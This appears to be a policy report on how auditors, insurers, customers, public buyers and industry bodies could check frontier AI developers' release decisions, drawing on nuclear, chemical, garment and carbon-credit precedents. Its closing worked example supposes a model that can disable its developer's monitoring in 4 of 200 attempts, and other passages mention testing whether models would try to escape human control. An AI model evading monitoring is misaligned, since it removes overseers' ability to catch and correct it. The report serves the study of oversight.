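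A medical device case shows how little a certificate may cover. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to at least 300,000 women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the business records, which could have revealed purchases of the wrong silicone. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that European rules did not require such checks. The EU's highest court agreed in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make these checks, though they had to act on warning signs. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

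Carbon credits may be the closest comparison with AI, because auditors have to judge something nobody can observe, such as whether loggers would have cut down a forest if nobody had paid to protect it. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real cuts in emissions. They also examined 95 projects known for serious exaggeration to see whether a few careless auditors had approved them all. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest carbon credit registry, had validated at least one of the 95.

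Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked 95 bad projects out of 2,485. This is a good reason not to use the figure to measure how often auditors fail, because an auditor who examined 30 Verra projects chosen at random would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one of the 95. But the figure makes it unlikely that the exaggeration came from one or two bad auditors.

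### Weil's case against licensed verifiers

Weil expects the same failures from licensed verifiers (IVOs). An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among several will look for the most lenient. Weil also warns that if a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to do only what the certificate requires, whereas the threat of being sued would give it a reason to reduce risk in any way worth the cost.

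According to Weil, defenders of IVOs reply that the government could revoke the licence of any IVO that graded too easily. He answers that officials would then need much of the verifiers' expertise, as well as the independence to resist powerful companies.

The evidence from Gujarat gives Weil some support, because auditors there filed false reports even though they could lose their certificates. But the board rarely had good evidence against them until the colleges repeated a fifth of the readings. The American audit studies also suggest that inspecting a sample helps. So the threat of losing a licence may deter false reports if officials check some of the auditors' work.

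This defence is weaker for the most dangerous models. Competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control, whereas two laboratories measuring the same waste water can get similar results. An IVO accused of leniency could usually defend its judgement as reasonable, so officials might hesitate to revoke its licence.

Defenders also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose product-safety tests people trust even though manufacturers pay for them. Weil replies that the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want honest testing. By contrast, the victims of a cyberattack by an AI model may have no connection to its developer.

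### Remedies when few auditors can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time in organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Any reform would have to rely on a small number of experts, at least at first.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would need while auditors are scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Developers could not shop for leniency | Several auditors able to do the same job |
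| Common fund | Developers would not control the auditor's fee | A compulsory levy and guaranteed access |
| Rotation | Auditors would not grow too close to a developer | A qualified successor, or new people within the same organisation |
| Licensing | Officials could exclude bad auditors | Enough spare capacity to survive losing one |
| Inspector of auditors | Auditors would expect somebody to repeat their work | Experts who don't work for the auditors or developers |
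| Liability for false reports | A careless auditor would lose money | Insurance for auditors and protection for honest mistakes |
| Insurers as clients | The payer would have a reason to want accuracy | Insurers with a lot to lose, and evaluators who don't also depend on developers |

Random assignment works well with a common fund, and raising the money is a small obstacle. If five developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the levy would have to raise $25 million a year. Assignments could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work where each new auditor has to spend time learning about the company. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, a public body could hire it directly for that test and assign the rest of the audit at random.

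Getting such a reform passed may be harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study and let issuers keep choosing their own agencies.

A fund would also leave AI evaluators dependent on developers for access. METR took no payment for its October assessment of Anthropic, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do another. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can discourage evaluators from reporting unwelcome findings. Plants in Gujarat risked closure and the loss of water and electricity if they failed to submit an audit. An AI law would need a comparable penalty for refusing access, or developers could shut out a critical evaluator even if they didn't control its fee.

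Many independence rules assume that auditors have plenty of clients. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with five clients that paid equal fees would get 20% from each. It could take on work outside frontier AI to reduce that share, or regulators could set a higher limit.

Rotation has a similar problem, because with only two qualified auditors and a three-year limit, each developer would return to its old auditor after three years. Replacing the people who do the audit, rather than the firm, would require fewer organisations, and the factory study gives some reason to think it would help. But Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, and the audits were still unreliable.

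Scarcity also makes a licence harder to revoke. In 2005 American prosecutors settled a tax-shelter case against KPMG without convicting the firm, and many observers thought they feared losing another large auditor so soon after Andersen's collapse. If three organisations audited every frontier developer, shutting one would remove about a third of the capacity. Officials could instead fine it, ban individual staff or stop it taking new clients. Tougher licensing can also cause a shortage. Europe tightened its rules for medical-device certifiers after the PIP scandal, and in 2023 it had to extend manufacturers' deadlines, partly because certifiers lacked the capacity to process all the applications.

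Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. It could, for example, give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether it reached the same conclusion. Government institutes might do this without drawing staff away from private auditors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff at the time of their paper, could re-check auditors' work as Gujarat's engineering colleges did at plants they never audited themselves.

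Making auditors liable for false reports could discourage carelessness, but an evaluation organisation could pay only a tiny part of the damage from an AI catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues worry that small evaluators would refuse to examine the riskiest models. They favour protecting auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still sue somebody. This protection should not cover a report that the auditor knew was false.

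Under Weil's insurance mandate, insurers could hire the evaluators. The factory study suggests that a client who wants the truth gets a more critical report, but Weil concedes that insurers' incentive to seek the truth fails for the most extreme disasters. Because there are so few evaluators, an insurer might also hire one that hopes to work for the same developer next year. A rule against taking money from both the insurer and the developer would prevent this, but it would leave even fewer evaluators.

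## Corporate customers and public buyers

A business that relies on an AI model for its software or call centre wants to know whether the model works and keeps its data confidential. Because it pays the developer, it can ask questions before it signs and leave if it dislikes the answers. Large buyers have used this leverage to protect their own data. They have done much less to protect other people from harm, and in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions meant to do so.

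### What a large buyer can ask for

Before signing, a buyer can ask for test results, certificates from outside auditors and proof of insurance. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers that can't show they are insured. The contract can require the developer to report incidents by a deadline, notify the buyer of changes to the model, and give the buyer's auditors access. It can also include an indemnity, which is a promise to pay certain claims made against the buyer. A buyer can also wait before adopting a new model, or build its systems so that it can switch suppliers quickly.

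Developers have made their largest concessions where the customer would otherwise bear the loss. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data businesses sent through its API unless they agreed, and Sam Altman later explained that customers clearly wanted this. For most other losses, standard contracts cap what the developer owes, often at about a year's fees. CSIS points out that such caps leave the remaining risk with the companies using the models.

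Small buyers mostly have to accept the seller's terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document tool to a government department but gets its AI under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. European banks can ask for far more. Since January 2025, an EU law called DORA has required their contracts for critical computing services to include audit rights and an exit plan. The law is meant to keep banks running, so a bank's auditor would look for likely outages and data leaks. The auditor would have little reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

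A buyer's refusal can be short-lived. After xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Wired reported that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had dropped a planned deal with xAI. By late September, GSA was offering Grok for 42 cents per agency.

Cloud companies that distribute a model have more influence than ordinary customers, but they also want to launch early. In late 2022, Microsoft gave people in India a test version of Bing that used the unreleased GPT-4, without the approval it had agreed to get from a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

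### What certificates cover

Few buyers can test a frontier model properly, so many look for a certificate.

| Certificate | What auditors examine | Dangerous capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls, such as who can reach customers' data | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company organises its management of AI | Covered only as far as the company's own procedures address them |
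| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent, with new technical tests every quarter | Some safeguards against help with cyberattacks and weapons |

In January 2025, Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. Auditors check that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that the company has procedures for assessing them. A developer could follow those procedures, learn that a model is dangerous, and still release it without losing the certificate.

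AIUC-1, a standard written by the insurer AIUC, comes closer to covering the dangers that safety frameworks address. It has more than 50 controls in six areas. Two of the controls in the "Society" area concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent, which is a product built on a model, and the seller decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. A certified customer-service agent might refuse to discuss nerve agents while its underlying model explains them to people who access it another way.

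The seller also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that they would lose money by certifying unsafe agents. That is a fair answer for ordinary failures, but AIUC's insurance pays at most $50 million, so a catastrophe would cost it little more than a bad chatbot error at a large customer.

### Banks and Claude Mythos

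On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, and withheld it from general release. The first partners to get access included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026). About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access (Gulf Times, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*).

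Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of leading banks to discuss the danger. The banks responded mainly by trying to get the model. US officials encouraged them to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon among those testing it (Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). Deutsche Bank's chief executive said that everyone was trying to get access (Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, 2026). The head of Germany's central bank urged equal access to prevent misuse, and within two weeks of the launch Anthropic was planning to include European banks (Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026).

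This was sensible for the banks and probably good for the public, since a bank that fixes a flaw before criminals find it is safer no matter who gets the model later. But the banks pressed for wider access. The decision to hold Mythos back seems to have come from Anthropic, whose trustees had advised on the release, though the government may have had some influence. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to withhold the model "until our officials have figured everything out" (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*). Anthropic had restricted access from the start, so it is unclear how much the officials changed.

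A staged release gives defenders a head start, but other customers will also have good reasons to ask for early access. If a hospital or a power company makes the same argument as a bank, the developer has to decide where to stop granting it, and it loses a sale each time it refuses.

### The Pentagon's demand for looser terms

Under a contract signed in July 2025, Claude became the first frontier model approved for the US government's classified networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept those two prohibitions (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

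In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic (Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). In March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

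Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under two different laws, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled the designation illegal, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected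 the full court to grant one.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how a country's armed forces use a tool, and a supplier that can switch off a function in wartime is a risk. But the same argument applies to any restriction. A government could use the same pressure against a developer that refuses to help with cyberattacks, even if the developer adopted that rule to protect the public.

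Anthropic kept both restrictions and still completed the largest stock market listing on record, in November, so it could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A developer that depended more on military work might have given in. Winning in court wouldn't have brought the Pentagon back. The California ruling left it free to choose other suppliers, and it planned to finish removing Claude by the end of September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

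### New terms for federal agencies

GSA nearly made a similar demand on behalf of the whole government. The March 2026 draft of its standard AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have let the government use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' own policies. It would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. Contractors objected, and GSA removed both provisions in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

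The final clause took effect on 19 October and includes some terms a safety-minded buyer would want. Agencies can run their own automated tests, including for safety, and stop using a model at any time. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They must report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreement (Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

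These terms help an agency protect itself from a model it already uses, but they don't let the agency see test results before a public launch. The seven-day notice can also arrive after the weaker safeguards are in place.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

A careful customer may still want a dangerous release. In the invented example, releasing early gains the developer $3 billion and adds a 1% risk of a $1,000 billion disaster. Suppose the developer has 1,000 large customers, each of which would gain $2 million from getting the model sooner and lose $100 million in the disaster. A 1% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million, so each customer prefers the early release. Together the customers gain $2 billion and have an expected loss of $1 billion, while people who are not customers have an expected loss of $9 billion.

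A single customer that refused to buy would achieve almost nothing, since the developer would release the model anyway. The customer would give up $2 million and still face the same danger. The developer already expects to lose $1 billion of its own money, so customers would have to withhold business worth more than $2 billion in profit to make it wait. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million in revenue.

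Customers are a more useful check when they are also likely victims of misuse. A bank that fears AI-assisted hacking has a reason to care about safeguards even on models it doesn't use, and large banks spend enough on technology to get a developer's attention. But a bank has no special reason to pay more for a model that is less helpful to bioterrorists.

### Switching to open-weight models

A buyer that finds a developer too expensive or too strict can download an open-weight model, one with published weights, and run it on its own computers. This weakens both cautious buyers and cautious developers. If safeguards make a hosted model slower or more likely to refuse requests, some customers will switch to a model without them.

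Contract terms are also hard to apply to models that anyone can download for free. GSA's clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data. A company that only publishes weights doesn't handle this data, so the clause doesn't seem to bind it, even if a contractor builds a product on its model. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had called the duties in the June draft unworkable for open-weight developers.

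Customers have less leverage from threatening to switch developers when they need the most capable models. Banks wanted Mythos because it found flaws that other models missed, so a less capable model would not have met their needs, even if it were free. A developer with a clear lead can therefore refuse more of its customers' requests, including requests for caution.

### When buyers made factories safer

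Clothing brands are a useful comparison because the people in danger are the workers in their suppliers' factories, not the brands' customers. Many brands have had voluntary codes of conduct since the 1990s. Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and concluded in 2007 that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a Karachi factory that had received a respected labour certificate a few weeks earlier.

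On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories inside it for foreign buyers without reporting the structural danger. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which differed from the voluntary codes in several ways:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports.
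- Brands had to help make repairs affordable, and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out.
- Unions shared control of the Accord and could take a brand to binding arbitration.

More than 200 brands joined, covering roughly 1,600 factories. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many repairs were late. Unions used the arbitration clause against two brands, and one of them agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

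It is harder to show that the binding terms were the cause. A rival scheme of mainly North American companies, which gave unions much less power, reported a similar rate of repairs. Both schemes had competent inspectors, and both could cut off a factory from many buyers at once, so these features may have mattered more than arbitration. Bangladesh's government also tightened its rules after the disaster. Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial at 84 factories in which buyers from the rival scheme enforced a legal requirement for safety committees. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, without measurable harm to the businesses.

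Even the Accord's inspections left out boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory it covered. A certificate for an AI agent has the same kind of gap if it leaves out the model the agent runs on.

Large AI customers could copy the Accord by jointly hiring evaluators and agreeing not to adopt a model until its developer had fixed the serious problems the evaluators found. But a brand could move its orders among thousands of factories, while a company that wants the best AI model has only a handful of suppliers. The brands also acted after a disaster that their customers had seen on television.

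### Audits and insurance in public procurement

Brundage and colleagues want governments to use public contracts to require frontier AI audits, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence, and to make developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

Governments can impose contract terms quickly, as GSA did when it put its clause into effect without waiting for a formal rule. A developer that has paid for an audit to win one contract can also show it to every other customer. Unlike a private customer, a government is supposed to consider people who aren't party to the contract.

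The effect would depend on what the contract covers. An audit of only the product an agency buys would be as narrow as AIUC-1. A government could instead require an up-to-date audit of the whole company, including its internal models, and end the contract if the company released any frontier model without one. That would tie the purchase to release decisions, but it would influence only developers that wanted the contract more than an early launch.

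CSIS cites tanker insurance as a purchasing condition that was almost impossible to avoid. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and Europe cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, tankers stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. A developer can avoid a single government's demand for AI audits by selling elsewhere, much as a tanker could avoid a single port. The demand would be much harder to avoid if several governments and the large cloud companies made it together.

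An insurance requirement would have a smaller effect for now, because a developer could meet it with a specialist policy that covers everyday errors but not a catastrophe.

Agencies might also waive either requirement when they badly want a model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to require audits and insurance by law rather than contract by contract, since the official negotiating the purchase may be the one who wants fewer safeguards.

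## Industry bodies and links between the checks

A board, an insurer or a large customer may make one developer delay a release, but its rivals can still go ahead. In the invented example, the firm gains $3 billion from an early release and expects to lose $1 billion of its own money. Suppose $2.5 billion of the gain is business that would go to rivals during a delay. If every developer waited, the firm would give up only $0.5 billion and avoid the $1 billion expected loss, so it would welcome a joint delay it could rely on. But it would be tempted to break the agreement, because a firm that releases while the others wait takes their customers.

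Anthropic has described itself as being in much the same position. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

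### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 threatened every American company that ran a reactor, because the public and the regulator did not distinguish much between good and bad operators. Before the end of that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is a history of what followed the accident.

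INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work and compare them with the best in the industry, not with the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses could suffer from an accident there.

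Poor grades can also cost operators money. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. A separate liability scheme under the Price-Anderson Act compensates the plants' neighbours. The mutual protects neighbours only indirectly, because an accident that harms them would probably wreck the reactor too. An AI model, by contrast, could help to kill thousands of people without damaging its developer's property.

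Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company's leaders did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that management was still failing, and the company's top executives left in 1988. INPO's warning seems to have had far more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

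American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it usually had fewer than one. Average output rose from 56% of the maximum to about 90%. Nobody can say with confidence how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare, and other things changed too. The regulator tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants. Later, larger companies bought many reactors, which the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked to a rise of about 10% in output.

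Both INPO and the regulator also missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Outsiders had little chance of catching such an oversight, because INPO's reports are confidential. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold reports INPO gave it voluntarily.

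### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and emergencies that its members had to adopt. In the early years, members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

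Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions data from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than comparable companies and improved more slowly. These findings suggest that a company could use the programme's good name without doing much to earn it. They don't prove that the programme made members worse, since companies with poor records had more reason to join.

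Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than similar plants but had considerably fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion stops production and costs the company money, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, an AI industry body would probably be better at preventing embarrassing product failures than misuse that hurts outsiders.

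In the mid-2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors and to publish more of its members' results. However, each company chooses and pays its own auditors, who mainly check whether it has a sound management system rather than whether its emissions are falling. Researchers have studied this later period much less, so it is uncertain how much certification reduced pollution.

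INPO had several advantages over the early Responsible Care. Its inspectors came from outside the company, its grades affected insurance, and a regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO. Its members also had less to hide from one another, because most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help win its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a peer inspector would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

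### The planned AI standards body

In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint organisation to develop best practices and support safety research (CNN, 2023). It has no power over releases. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, in which independent experts would review models (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). He based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the authority of the SEC.

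Hassabis's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Neither proposal was adopted. A draft executive order lost support inside the White House, and the companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

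On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch an AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had not publicly launched it by early December.

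According to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and define how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models.

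As planned, the body would resemble the early Responsible Care more than INPO. It has no insurer backing it, no American regulator that can halt a release, and no power over companies that don't join. A member that waited for an assessment could still lose customers to Meta. Some people in the industry worry instead that the founders would write standards their smaller rivals can't meet.

Its independence is also uncertain. The planners reportedly considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers, though they may not have approached either. METR evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about accrediting METR.

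### Sharing the cost of a disaster

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would each owe a share of the rest, much as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. This would give developers a stronger reason to watch one another. Weil supports the proposal for harms too large for insurance.

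Suppose the invented example has five developers, each worth $100 billion, and one of them causes the $1,000 billion disaster. If the other four also had to pay, up to everything they own, victims could collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The early release would then give each rival a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion each, or $4 billion in total.

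The firm planning the release would still expect to lose only $1 billion, so its own decision would not change. The rule works only if the rivals learn of the risk and can put at least $2 billion of pressure on the firm, for instance through the premiums of a mutual insurer. If each rival's liability were capped at $10 billion, the four would expect to lose only $0.4 billion in total, which would remove most of their motive to act. The cap would have to exceed $50 billion each before their combined expected loss was greater than the $2 billion the firm would give up by waiting.

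Rivals also benefit when a competitor's product is late, and the firm would have trouble telling their sincere objections from commercially motivated ones. One careless developer could also bankrupt four careful ones, which is harsh if they had no way to stop it.

### Antitrust limits

Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to put that pressure on each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead points out that developers who agree to pause are agreeing not to bring products to market, which looks like a restriction of output. The terms that would make a pause credible, such as verification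 and penalties for leaving, would also help prove that an agreement existed.

Safety might not be an accepted defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument, saying that the law assumes competition is good. AI developers could argue that their case is different because the people at risk are mostly not customers, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument.

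Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, other developers should pause work on similar models, and all should resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but then rivals may keep working. A formal agreement between developers carries the most risk. The scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with a shared auditor that could trigger a pause, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

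On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026)). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, which made subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Their evidence is public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Similar statements from several executives in one week don't prove an agreement, but companies that lose such cases pay triple damages, so even a weak claim can discourage cooperation.

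Developers have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, partly because industries have used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards before. Many of them wanted official guidance instead, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance in February (Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

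Antitrust law probably allows a good deal of cooperation short of a pause. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Common tests and incident reports look much safer legally than agreed release dates. But developers sharing information in 2026 about attempts to copy their models were unsure what they could legally tell one another, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

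### One audit finding, followed through the system

Boards, investors, insurers, auditors and customers could act on a danger without any agreement between rivals, but they would have to know about it. Suppose that on 1 March an evaluator working inside a developer finds that a new model can switch off the company's monitoring in 4 of 200 attempts. The developer plans to release the model on 29 March. The company has a board safety committee, an insurance policy renewed in January, a bank loan, and a large customer that asks for audit certificates.

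Managers receive the draft report on 5 March. They argue that 4 failures in 200 are too few to matter and ask for more tests, which take a week. If the evaluator's contract guarantees the board the full text, the safety committee reads it on 13 March. Otherwise, the committee may get only one reassuring paragraph from management. Directors who read the full report must take it seriously under their oversight duty, but they can still approve the release in good faith.

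The insurer hears nothing about the evaluator's report, because the evaluator has promised confidentiality and the developer's lawyers, like those who advise hacked companies, don't want it passed on. The insurer may ask about the model when the policy comes up for renewal ten months later. It can then raise the premium for the following year, but customers will have been using the model since March.

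The bank's loan contract has no safety terms, so the developer doesn't have to report anything to the bank. A promise to disclose serious findings in the quarterly accounts wouldn't have helped much, since the bank would receive the first-quarter accounts after the release. The customer asks for a certificate and gets a genuine one from the previous autumn, but it covers an older model. The release goes ahead on time without anyone having broken a rule.

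Suppose instead that the insurer, the bank and the customer all have access to the evaluator's work and depend on it. If the evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, there is a 20% chance that all three will miss it. Three independent evaluators of the same skill would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Real evaluators share methods and training, so the true figure would be in between. There are also too few evaluators for each check to have its own.

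Linking the checks would also lead the developer to press the evaluator much harder to soften an adverse finding, since one report could increase the premium, block a loan and delay a large sale. Staff might also be less candid, which is partly why INPO keeps its reports private. As a compromise, the evaluator could tell the insurer, bank and customer only whether it has an unresolved objection to a named model. That would reveal few secrets, and each could then ask the developer for more information before committing any money.

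Contracts could make several of these links binding, and a law could do so for every developer.

| Link | What a contract could require | What a law could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator to board | The full report goes to the safety committee and managers on the same day | A board vote before release, with written reasons for overruling an objection |
| Evaluator to insurer | Notice of an objection within two days, and no cover for the model until the developer resolves it | Compulsory cover, so that losing it matters |
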